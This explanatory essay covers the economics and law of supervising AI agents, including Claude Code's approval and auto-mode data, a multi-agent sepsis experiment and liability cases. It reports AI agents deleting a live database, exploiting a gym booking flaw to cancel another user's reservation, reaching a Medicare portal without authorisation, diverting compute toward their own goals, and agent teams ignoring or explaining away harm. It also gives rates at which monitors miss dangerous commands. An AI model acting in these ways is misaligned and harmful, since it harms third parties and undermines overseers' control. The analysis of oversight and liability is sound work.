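Under the basic rule, a deployer reviews either every action of a given kind or none of them, so a slightly better agent can end reviews entirely. For a deployer who bears the whole loss in the database example, the $2 review is worth doing as long as the agent causes harm more often than once in 135,000 actions. If the agent improves from one harmful action in 130,000 to one in 140,000, the deployer should stop reviewing. The expected loss per action then rises from 23 cents to $2.14, about nine times as much.

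Stopping is still the right decision because the combined cost of reviews and losses falls from $2.23 to $2.14. A firm can therefore have more accidents after upgrading to a better agent, even when nobody has been careless.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) studies similar jumps when an employee makes the decision and the employer has more at stake. The employee can do a task by hand, give it to an AI without checking the result, or give it to the AI and check, redoing the task if they find an error. The employee's expected payoff changes in proportion to the share of work delegated, so the best choice is to delegate everything or nothing, and a tiny difference in ability can switch the best choice from one to the other.

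In the paper's main example, the employee succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Success is worth 14 points more than failure to the employee and 26 points more to the employer. If the employee is poor at spotting the AI's errors, delegating lowers the success rate by 10 percentage points and the employee's expected reward by 1.4 points. Such an employee does the task by hand if the effort of doing so is equivalent to 1.39 points, but delegates everything and checks nothing if it is equivalent to 1.41. The value to the employer then falls from about 7.1 points to 4.9.

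Improving the AI can lower some employees' success rate. If the AI's success rate rises to 70%, delegating loses an employee only 0.7 points, so those who value their effort at between 0.7 and 1.4 points also stop working by hand. Their success rate falls from 75% to 70%. Employees who were already delegating improve from 65% to 70%, so the overall effect depends on how many people are in each group.

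Getting better at checking can also lower an employee's success rate at first. An employee whose effort is worth 1.25 points works by hand until they can catch about a fifth of the AI's errors. They then switch to delegating and checking, and their success rate drops from 75% to about 71%. It rises again as their checking improves further. According to Huang and colleagues, paying employees for checks that the employer can observe makes them more likely to verify what they delegate, though the size of the effect depends on their abilities.

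The numbers in this example are invented, but Huang and colleagues also show how to fit the model to real data, using a clinician who diagnosed 38 patients with and without AI. The clinician matched the experts on every condition in 44.7% of cases alone and 39.5% with the AI, but took about a third less time with it. This fits the model's trade-off between accuracy and time, although the difference in accuracy is only two patients.

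Across a whole firm, the changes would probably be more gradual, because employees differ in ability and tasks differ in difficulty, so they wouldn't all switch at once. When Huang and colleagues add a cost that rises faster as an employee delegates more, some employees delegate only part of their work, and the change is gradual instead of sudden. Better AI could still lead to worse results.

### When firms use agents too little

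A deployer can also overestimate the risk. Suppose a database task is worth $4 and costs $2.35 when the agent does it with a review, for a gain of $1.65. A deployer who bears the whole loss but thinks the agent is ten times as dangerous as it is will expect a cost of $5.05 and reject the agent. At 1,000 tasks a month, that mistake forgoes nearly $20,000 a year. It is also hard to discover, because an unused agent has no track record that would show its true error rate.

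Fear of a loss that nobody has priced can have the same effect. Limited assets make a firm careless about losses to others, but the owner of a small firm may reasonably avoid a small chance of losing the business. If an insurer covered that loss for a known premium, the owner could compare the premium with the agent's benefits.

Hydari and Muzaffar (2026), in *Redrawing the AI Map*, explain why cheap agents may not take over some work even when they can do it well. Some results are useful only if a responsible person can defend them and sign off on them. A firm might let an outside agent extract data from documents but keep the final approval of an audit in-house, because checking the audit is expensive and the firm can't easily transfer responsibility for it. The paper offers a theory with illustrations, not measurements. Keeping the work in-house may be the cheapest way to make sure someone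 checks it.

Agents can also benefit outsiders, and a deployer may ignore those benefits just as it ignores outsiders' losses. One of the tasks that became worthwhile for the deployer when the compute cost fell was worth $1.75 to the deployer but had a total cost of $3.05 across everyone affected. If that task also saved customers $1.50 of waiting time, its total benefit would be $3.25, and it would be worth doing. When customers receive much of the benefit, a deployer who bears the whole loss may use agents too little.

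Firms can also check too much. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (2026) models a seller that chooses how much verification to provide based only on its own profit. The seller provides too little if more verification would benefit buyers and other sellers on balance, and too much if it would harm them. A review that protects a firm from rare complaints but makes every customer wait a day could be excessive in this sense.

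One firm's decision also affects prices elsewhere, which complicates the decision further. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models firms whose AI agents may divert computing capacity from useful work to a goal of their own, such as a high test score. The more capacity agents divert across the economy, the greater the chance of a loss that hits everyone. Each firm treats that chance as fixed, so firms can invest too much in AI in the one-sector version of the model.

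In an example with two sectors, the result can reverse. More AI in the sector that makes devices leaves software relatively scarce and raises its price. Useful work then becomes more rewarding for the software firms' agents, so they divert less capacity, and the total diverted across both sectors falls. The market invests too little in AI for devices because no firm accounts for this benefit. Pinter finds that in this example a small charge on AI capacity makes people better off in one sector and worse off in the other, so a uniform charge could discourage beneficial investment.

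## What deployers do in practice

Deployers can err by skipping reviews that are worth their cost or by keeping agents away from work they would do well. The most detailed public data on how people supervise agents come from Anthropic, which sells the coding agent Claude Code and tracks its use. Claude Code's users mostly write software, so the figures may not apply to agents that handle orders or customer accounts.

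### Approving 97 prompts in 100

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked the user before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approve 97% of these permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them before starting work.

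Careless users would approve most prompts, but so would careful users of a safe agent. If 1 prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who rejects every dangerous one and nothing else approves 99.9% of prompts, and someone who never reads them approves 100%. The higher rejection rate for plans is also ambiguous, because people may read plans more carefully or plans may just contain more to disagree with.

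The approval rate also excludes actions that users no longer review. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without an approval prompt, and many of those rules allowed almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts turned off.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to find out whether people read the prompts. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

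This is much better evidence of carelessness than the approval rate, because here the right answer was known. But the testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, so a wrong approval did them no harm. People whose own database was at risk might read more carefully.

The study also tested auto mode, in which a second AI model, rather than the user, checks each action. Auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constant prompts wear people out, but notes that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through and asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

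Auto mode missed 116 commands, and the testers caught 6 of those, or about 5%. In the previous section's database example, using both AI and human review was worthwhile assuming a person would catch 90% of what the AI missed. That assumption was for a careful two-minute review, whereas the testers were clicking through prompts.

A five-second glance at a prompt costs about 8 cents if the user's time is worth $60 an hour. For an action with an expected loss of $3, a 13.6% catch rate prevents 41 cents of loss, so the glance is worthwhile if nothing else checks the action. Once auto mode has checked it, the glance prevents less than 2 cents of loss, which is less than it costs. Anthropic has also stopped charging subscribers on its individual and team plans for the automatic check, so that review now costs them almost nothing.

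Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, but its own experiment suggests that a prompt alone won't get them to review those changes well.

### What changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares new and experienced users. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with every action approved automatically about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

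Anthropic interprets this as experienced users still overseeing the agent, but by watching and stepping in rather than approving each step. That is plausible, but few of the common reasons for interrupting have much to do with danger. In 32% of interruptions the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Interrupting also works only if the user has time to do it, and the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds.

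The comparison also mixes learning with selection. It covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when Anthropic published in February had averaged about five a day. These are enthusiasts who kept using the product. Someone who lost a database in the second week may well have quit before reaching 750 sessions.

### Does checking follow the stakes?

If deployers allocated reviews well, they would check dangerous actions more often than harmless ones. The same study comes closest to testing whether they do. Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls from firms that build their own agents on its models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls. That figure is probably too high, because Claude sometimes labeled calls as having human involvement when they had none.

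People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Complex tasks aren't necessarily high-stakes, since writing a compiler is complex but fairly harmless, while deleting a customer's records takes one line. The drop therefore doesn't by itself show that people check less when mistakes matter more.

Claude also rated groups of similar calls from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. Few groups scored high on both, which is consistent with deployers supervising risky work more closely. But the ratings are rough. Autonomous cryptocurrency trading received an average risk rating of 2.2, lower than the 4.4 for retrieving patients' medical records, and Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real.

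Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible. If a deployer could identify these in advance and spend $2 reviewing each one, review would add an average of 1.6 cents per action, well below the six-cent compute cost. But identifying them is hard. The PocketOS agent guessed that its deletion would affect only the staging environment, and a reviewer who relied on its description might have approved it.

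Auto mode already varies its checking roughly this way. According to Anthropic, actions that only read files skip the check, as do edits inside the project, which version control can undo. Most other actions get a quick yes-or-no check, and only those that fail it get a slower one. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the two checks together wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. They also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

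At that false-alarm rate, a session with 26 harmless actions would have about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm. Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked something in about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto, and calls this evidence that the check is "doing real work". False alarms alone could produce that figure if sessions were about that long. Like a high approval rate, a count of blocked actions shows little unless someone finds out which actions were dangerous.

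### Severity and outcomes

Anthropic has published one comparison of manual approval and auto mode that includes severity. The company took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged and had a model rate the harm in each from 0 to 10. A score of 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm rated 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode.

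These figures cover only flagged sessions, and the post doesn't give the share of all sessions flagged in each mode. If auto-mode sessions were flagged three times as often, perhaps because they run longer, serious harm would be slightly more common per session in auto mode. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The comparison is still more useful than the approval rate because it includes what happened after the approval, though it doesn't put a dollar value on the harm.

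Data from firms that have suffered a loss could show whether experience makes them more careful. Replit, Railway and Amazon all announced tighter controls after their incidents, but none seems to have published how often people now review actions or how many mistakes the reviewers catch.

Anthropic keeps an internal log of agents' misbehaviour, such as attempting changes to a live database and deleting shared code branches after misreading an instruction. It used examples like these to decide what auto mode should block, then tested the new check on the 52 real cases. The test measures how many such actions the check would stop, but not whether incidents at Anthropic have become rarer or less costly.

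### Why teams of agents check less

Agents can also check their own work, but they do so less in teams. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same jobs to a single agent and to a team of nine, with one project manager and eight coders. They ran each arrangement about 30 times on each of five Claude models.

In one job, the agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 a patient. It couldn't do both, because catching 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients would cost an average of at least $1,445 a patient, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

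Teams of agents favoured saving money more than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's software had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's, so it missed about 16 more of the 28 patients. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for the two weaker models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A deployer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from the model's general ability or its results on another task.

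Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to "diffusion of responsibility", a term from research on why bystanders fail to help in emergencies. Each coder wrote one module. Teams were less likely to test the finished system on real data, so they found its failures less often. When they did find one, they were less likely to try to fix it and more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as another agent's job.

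The researchers then tried different ways of organising the team. The table shows how much each raised the share of sepsis cases caught, compared with the ordinary team. It also shows how much of that gain remained after accounting for whether any agent tested the system, found harm and tried to fix it.

| Arrangement | Gain over ordinary team (points) | Gain left after accounting for checking | Share explained by checking |
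|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 | 6% |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 | 62% |

One of the eight coders served as safety lead, responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any file. The manager wrote the safety document, a specification, before dividing up the work. The document didn't lead to more testing, but it seems to have made the coders more cautious in their own modules. Using both the lead and the document worked most reliably, although they closed only part of the gap for Opus 4.6 on the news task. The gain from the group chat wasn't statistically significant.

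Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety didn't reliably help. Neither did requiring them to report concerns to the manager, or having agents review one another's modules, even with instructions to focus on safety. The safety lead differed from these measures because it gave one agent both the duty to check the whole system and the power to fix it.

The evidence for the explanation is weaker than the evidence for the gap. A Claude model labelled the agents' behaviour from their transcripts. It had to quote evidence for its labels, but it knew how each run had turned out, which could have influenced them. On the news task, checking consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. Anthropic made all the models and employs two of the paper's authors.

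A deployer who tests one agent and then deploys a team of agents could badly underestimate the chance of harm, and so skip worthwhile reviews. Appointing a safety lead would partly address this and takes little work, mostly a change to the agents' instructions.

### Are firms holding agents back?

Trout and colleagues report two survey figures that seem to conflict on whether firms are cautious or careless with AI. Some 60% of business leaders have deliberately slowed their adoption for fear of errors, but only one in five businesses has a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

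*CEOs are all in on AI but anxieties remain* (Apotheker, 2026) reports that 60% of CEOs admit they have "intentionally slowed implementation due to concerns over potential errors and malfunctions". The figure covers chief executives, not business leaders in general. The article doesn't specify how much they slowed implementation, or whether they slowed agents in particular or AI in general. Apotheker is a partner at Boston Consulting Group, which sponsored the survey and advises companies on AI.

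BCG's *As AI Investments Surge, CEOs Take the Lead* (2026) reports a sample of 2,360 executives, including 640 CEOs, and prints the wording of many questions, but not that one. Its other results don't suggest much reluctance. Only 6% of respondents said their organisation would pull back if its AI investments didn't pay off within 12 months, and half of the CEOs thought their job depended on getting AI right. Those CEOs may have a personal reason to deploy agents sooner than is good for the firm.

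The one-in-five figure comes from Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026). In August and September 2025, the consulting firm, which sells advice on AI, surveyed 3,235 managers and executives in 24 countries who were involved in their companies' AI projects. Of these, 21% reported having "a mature model for governance of autonomous agents". Respondents judged for themselves what counted as mature.

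At the time, only 23% of Deloitte's respondents said their company used agents at least moderately, and a company that barely uses agents has little need for a mature system to govern them. The published percentages don't show how many of the companies using agents at least moderately had mature governance. The share could be anywhere from zero to about nine in ten, so we can't tell whether the firms that relied on agents were checking them. Respondents expected moderate or heavier use to reach 74% within two years, so many firms would need to build governance systems quickly.

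In another survey, nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. Trout and colleagues see a "significant disconnect" between this and the 21%, but both groups could be right, because "adequate" is a lower standard than "mature" and the underwriters were judging AI risk in general.

A firm that can't yet check its agents may be right to wait, so slowing down doesn't by itself show that firms are too cautious. Showing that would require measuring what they lose by waiting. Anthropic argues that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It notes that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, while only about one Claude Code turn in a thousand lasted longer than 42 minutes. Anthropic cautions that these figures aren't directly comparable, because one measures human working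 time and the other the agent's running time. The model also succeeded at the five-hour tasks only half the time, which could easily justify closer supervision.

Anthropic also says that auto-mode users on its team and enterprise plans submit about 25% more code changes for review. If auto mode caused the increase, then manual prompts lead engineers to submit fewer changes, but busier engineers may just be more likely to turn auto mode on.

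Some firms have encouraged too much use of agents. *‘We may be flying blind’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a leaderboard at Amazon called KiroRank, which reportedly led employees to run agents on meaningless tasks to improve their ranking. Amazon shut it down on 29 May 2026, and says it was a trial version that only some employees used. While the leaderboard was still running, the company had already introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

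## How liability law assigns the loss

When an agent's mistake harms someone other than its deployer, the victim may be able to shift the loss back to the deployer by suing. The prospect of paying also raises the share of the loss the deployer expects to bear before anything has gone wrong. Imperfect law can still get the $2 review in the database example done, but only if it leaves the deployer with more than about 74% of the loss.

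### What the victim has to prove

Under negligence, people pay for harm only if they failed to take reasonable care. The victim must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, fell short of it and so caused a kind of loss that the law compensates. Under strict liability, the victim doesn't have to show that the defendant was careless. US courts apply it to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting, so a demolition company pays for a neighbour's broken windows even if it took every reasonable precaution.

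Product liability covers harm from defective products. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) explains that US law recognises defects in manufacturing, design and warnings. Manufacturers are usually strictly liable, but for design defects courts may compare the product with safer alternatives, which is close to asking whether the manufacturer took care. Harm from a service usually falls under negligence.

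AI agents are hard to classify under liability law because a firm buys an agent as software but uses it for work it would otherwise hire a person to do, and the classification could decide a case. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues for treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, which would spare the victim from having to prove the developer was careless.

### The Hand formula

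The best-known definition of reasonable care comes from the US appeals judge Learned Hand, in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). A tug's crew had shifted the mooring lines of some barges in New York harbour. One barge, the *Anna C*, broke loose, hit a tanker and sank with its cargo of flour. The bargee, whose job was to stay aboard, had been ashore for 21 hours. If he had been there to report the leak, nearby tugs could have kept the barge afloat.

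To decide whether the barge's owner shared the blame, Hand compared the burden of a precaution, *B*, with the probability of an accident, *P*, multiplied by the resulting injury, *L*. Someone who omits the precaution is negligent if *B* < *PL*. Hand put no numbers into the formula, but he concluded that the owner should have had a bargee aboard during working hours.

Few precautions remove a risk entirely, so economists compare *B* with the reduction in expected loss. In the database example, the review costs $2 and prevents $2.70 of expected loss, so a deployer who skips it is negligent. A cheaper check can change the answer. If the deployer already uses the two AI reviews from the earlier example, $1.30 of expected loss remains. A human review would prevent at most $1.17, less than its $2 cost, so skipping it would be reasonable.

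A deployer can't defend itself simply by showing that everyone else is careless too. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm that radio forecasts had warned about. Hardly any tugs carried reliable radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand still held the owner responsible because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. By the same reasoning, it isn't enough to point out that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts to show that approving them without reading is reasonable.

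Courts could also require too little care. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. If a court treated a five-second click as proof of care, a deployer could avoid liability by spending about 8 cents per action on those clicks. Including compute, it would pay 13 cents for an action whose expected cost to everyone was $2.72.

The formula also requires a probability, but a court sees only the case in which the harm happened. A judge who knows that a database was lost may overestimate how likely the loss looked beforehand. Deployers who keep records of harmless actions would have better evidence of the true rate of harm, though those records could also show that the deployers had underestimated it.

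### What careful deployers still don't pay for

Steven Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) distinguishes the level of care, or how carefully people act, from the level of activity, or how much they do. Courts can usually judge whether someone drove carefully, but they rarely ask whether the trip was worth making. When careful drivers decide whether to make a trip, negligence law therefore gives them no reason to consider the accidents that careful driving still causes.

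The same is true of a careful deployer. The review still leaves an expected loss of $0.30 per database action, and under negligence the deployer owes none of it. The deployer's cost is therefore $2.05, while the total cost to everyone is $2.35. The deployer will go ahead with tasks worth between $2.05 and $2.35 to it, which are a net loss to society if nobody else benefits from them.

Suppose a firm does 12,000 such tasks a year, each worth $2.20 to it. The firm gains $1,800 a year and leaves other people with $3,600 in expected losses. Strict liability makes the firm pay for those losses, so it stops doing the tasks. It still pays for reviews of its other tasks, because each review saves it $2.70 in expected damages.

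This table shows expected costs per action when the whole loss initially falls on other people.

| Rule | Deployer's assets | Deployer's cost without review | Deployer's cost with review | What the deployer does | Resulting cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | Any | $0.05 | $2.05 | Skips the review | $3.05 |
| Negligence | Ample | $3.05 | $2.05 | Reviews | $2.35 |
| Strict liability | Ample | $3.05 | $2.35 | Reviews | $2.35 |
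| Negligence | $150,000 | $1.55 | $2.05 | Skips the review | $3.05 |
| Strict liability | $150,000 | $1.55 | $2.20 | Skips the review | $3.05 |

The difference between negligence and strict liability matters less when the victims are the firm's own customers and know the risk. Shavell points out that such customers will pay less for a risky service, so the firm loses business even without a lawsuit. But customers often can't tell whether a supplier uses agents at all, let alone how often those agents make mistakes.

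Strict liability works less well when victims can also prevent the loss, because a customer who expects full compensation has little incentive to pay for a backup. Courts can restore some of that incentive by reducing damages for careless victims. But Shavell shows that when both sides can affect the risk, no liability rule leads both to choose the right level of activity.

### Deployers who can't pay

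In the table's last two rows, the choice of rule makes no difference because the firm is judgment-proof. It can pay at most half of the $300,000 loss, so it skips the review and accepts any task worth more than $1.55, although each action costs society $3.05.

Shavell analyses such cases in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) and shows that negligence can induce care from somewhat poorer defendants than strict liability can. In the database example, a negligence rule makes the review worthwhile for a deployer with more than $200,000 in assets, because a deployer who reviews owes nothing. Under strict liability the threshold is the earlier $222,000, because the deployer still pays for the harmful actions that the reviewer misses.

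A rich firm can also limit what it pays for harm by running its agents through a subsidiary with few assets, because courts seldom make a parent company pay its subsidiary's debts. Larger awards can't help if the subsidiary already can't pay ordinary ones. Lawmakers could instead require the deployer to carry insurance, or act before the harm happens.

### One destroyed database

Suppose a software company stores a wholesaler's order records, and its agent deletes them. No backup works, and the wholesaler loses $300,000. In the simple model, the company pays the full amount if it was careless, but in practice the wholesaler may recover far less.

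#### Contracts

The wholesaler would normally start with its contract with the software company. Suppliers commonly exclude liability for consequential losses, which here are the sales the wholesaler missed while it had no records. They also cap liability for direct losses, such as the cost of re-entering the records, often at the fees the customer paid over the previous year.

The software company might then try to recover the money from its model provider, whose terms are likely to be similar. If the company runs 1,000 actions a month at five cents each, it pays the provider $600 a year. A cap equal to a year's fees would limit its recovery to 0.2% of a $300,000 loss.

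The provider's disclaimer is easier to justify than the software company's, because the provider usually doesn't choose the agent's permissions. Gabison and Xian add that AI providers can't anticipate how customers will use their systems and don't want to take on risks they can't quantify. But when the software company's disclaimer leaves the loss with the wholesaler, the company has much less reason to check its agent, unless the wholesaler knew about the risk and negotiated a lower price.

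#### Purely economic loss in US tort law

Tort law, which covers wrongs outside contracts, often won't cover the loss. US courts generally refuse to compensate negligence victims for purely economic loss, meaning financial loss that doesn't result from injury to them or damage to their property. In *Robins Dry Dock & Repair Co. v. Flint* (1927), a dry dock damaged a ship's propeller, and the people who had chartered the ship lost two weeks' use of it. The Supreme Court denied them compensation for the delay because they didn't own the ship.

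The rule protects defendants from an almost unlimited number of claims. If the wholesaler's shops run out of stock, their suppliers, staff and customers may lose a little money too. California's Supreme Court applied the rule in 2019 to businesses that had lost income because of a huge gas leak near Los Angeles.

The wholesaler could argue that the deleted records were its property, but US courts have disagreed about whether data count as property. If the two sides have a contract, courts also tend to hold them to its terms. The shops have a weaker case because they lost only sales. So some of the earlier model's consequence cost stays with outsiders even if the deployer was plainly negligent and has plenty of money.

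#### The EU's new directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that, after a correction to the text, the directive covers products that come onto the market after 8 December 2026. The old rules still apply to earlier products.

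Some countries will be late in adopting the directive. In August, according to Reed Smith, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, and five countries had made no known public progress. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that Germany's parliament passed its law in October. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Austria's government still hadn't sent a bill to parliament on 4 December. People generally can't sue private companies under an EU directive until national law has adopted it, so those in late countries may have to wait for the new rights.

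The directive makes manufacturers liable without fault for damage from defective products, and it explicitly includes software and AI systems. This applies whether a customer installs the software or uses it through the cloud. Contracts can't exclude or cap this liability. When several manufacturers are responsible for the same damage, the victim can recover the full amount from any of them.

These rules would greatly help a victim in the wholesaler's position if the directive covered companies, but it compensates only natural persons. It also excludes data used for professional purposes. The table shows how the directive applies to several victims of the same deletion, assuming the agent was defective.

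| Victim | Compensation for the lost data? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The wholesaler, a company | No | The directive doesn't compensate companies |
| A self-employed photographer with clients' pictures | No | The photographer uses the data for work |
| A teacher with one file for both family and work | No | Any professional use excludes data |
| A family with private photographs and no backup | Yes | The data are private and the loss is real |
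| A family with a free, working backup | Probably not | Restoring the data costs nothing |

Under the directive, people can be compensated for damage to an object they use for both work and private purposes, such as a laptop, but not for damage to data they use for both. The stated reason for excluding such data is to avoid too many court cases. Purely economic loss doesn't trigger liability by itself either.

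The directive also targets businesses that make or supply products, so a firm that only uses someone else's agent will often fall outside it. A firm that builds its own agent may count as a manufacturer, because the definition includes those who develop a product for their own use.

So the directive does not improve the wholesaler's position. The wholesaler can still sue under national contract or negligence law, subject to the limits of those laws. The directive will do more for people whom an agent physically injures or whose private data it destroys. But many publicly recorded agent failures involve deleted business data, and the directive leaves the deployer's share of those losses roughly unchanged.

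### Moffatt and the chatbot's promise

Early decisions and laws on automated acts have mostly dealt with the simpler question of whether a company can blame the software. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. Its answer linked to the page with Air Canada's policy, which didn't allow applications after the trip.

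In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't responsible for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It also saw no reason customers should have to check one part of the website against another.

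Moffatt had paid C$1,630.36 for flights that should have cost C$979.48, and received the difference of C$650.88. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

Although the tribunal applied negligence law, the result was close to strict liability. Air Canada gave no information about the nature of its chatbot, and the tribunal concluded, without examining any testing, that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care. A company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have had a better defence. Air Canada also referred to its contract terms but didn't provide them, so the decision doesn't settle whether a well-drafted disclaimer would have protected the airline.

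The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave advice, but the reasoning extends easily to agents. If a company is responsible for the refund advice its software gives a customer, it would be strange if it weren't also responsible when the software cancels the customer's ticket.

### California rules out one defence

California has written a similar principle into law. Under AB 316, now section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, people who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend themselves by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The bill's sponsor called it "a simple but powerful guardrail" in Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025).

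AB 316 doesn't make anyone strictly liable. It leaves in place the general rule, restated in a 2025 analysis for the California Legislature, that people are responsible for injuries they cause through a "want of ordinary care". A deployer who did the $2 review could therefore still argue that it had been careful and owed nothing for the remaining $0.30.

FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* also preserves defences based on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The foreseeability defence could bring back part of the "the agent did it" defence that the law excludes, because a deployer can still argue that no reasonable person would have expected an agent with that task to delete a database. This argument should get weaker as such incidents become better known. After PocketOS, a deployer would struggle to convince a court that it couldn't have foreseen a coding agent finding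 and using a token with excessive permissions.

### A gym class and a Medicare portal

An Australian case that became public in August 2026 involved a much smaller loss. A man called Andrew in news reports had asked OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude, to get him into a popular gym class. According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), the agent used a security flaw to book him into classes months beyond the normal limit.

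Andrew asked the agent to move him up a waiting list, and it found that the booking system let one user cancel another's reservation. It removed the person at the top of the list, which moved Andrew from fourth place to third. The Next Web's *Told to book a gym class, an AI agent hacked the website* reports that Andrew asked the agent to undo this, but the booking system returned an error.

The Next Web says the case falls into "something of a legal vacuum" and quotes the technology lawyer Hayden Delaney as saying that "only a legal person can be liable at law". Delaney's point rules out suing the agent, but not suing Andrew, OpenClaw's developers, Anthropic or the gym. The law firm Mallesons lists negligence, contract, privacy and consumer protection among the laws relevant to agents in Australia. It is unclear how those laws divide responsibility among several parties, and no court has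 yet had to decide that in this case.

The Hand formula gives a rough idea of the arguments. The gym could have taken the routine precaution of checking whether users owned the reservations they were cancelling. Andrew could have taken a few seconds to require the agent to ask before changing anything that belonged to someone else, but a court would also consider whether he had any reason to expect the agent to make such changes. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the government's cyber security agency, responded by advising people to limit agents to low-risk tasks and to review their actions. Future users who ignore that advice may find it harder to argue that a similar incident was unforeseeable.

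The person who lost the place has little reason to sue. Moffatt paid C$125 in tribunal fees to recover C$650.88 from Air Canada, which later reimbursed the fees. A place on a waiting list is worth far less than those fees. When losses are small and spread across thousands of people, the deployer may end up paying for almost none of them under any liability rule, even if the total is large.

A second Australian case concerns criminal law. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, during the company's research. Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered the incident around 11 August and notified the agency that runs the portal on 10 September. The agent reached aggregate statistics and internal file names, and the deputy prime minister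 called the incident "relatively minor".

The lawyer Blaine Hattie told Information Age that offences such as unauthorised access to data are hard to apply to agents. An agent can't legally have intent, so prosecutors would have to prove the intent or knowledge of the person or company behind it. A victim suing for negligence wouldn't have to prove intent, but would have to show a loss that the law compensates, and aggregate statistics may not provide one. A government taskforce was considering both law enforcement and new legislation when the article appeared in late September.

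### Who should pay?

In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, law professor Ryan Calo expects that US courts won't impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if the courts consider AI socially useful. Victims would then have to show negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. Legal scholars disagree about whether negligence liability is enough.

#### Herbosch: adjust existing law

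Herbosch thinks ordinary tort law can handle AI agents with targeted changes. He objects to "technological exceptionalism", the assumption that a new technology needs new legal rules. Judges already decide cases with uncertain causes, such as medical malpractice cases where nobody can be sure that proper treatment would have saved the patient.

Many checks on agents are cheap but unreliable. In Song's study, two reviews by the model that had done the work caught 42.7% of planted errors. If such reviews cost 20 cents and caught the same share of harmful database actions, they would prevent $1.28 of expected loss, so skipping them would be negligent. But a victim usually has to prove that the precaution would more likely than not have prevented the harm. Reviews that catch only 42.7% of errors don't meet that standard, so the victim would lose and the deployer would pay nothing for skipping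 them.
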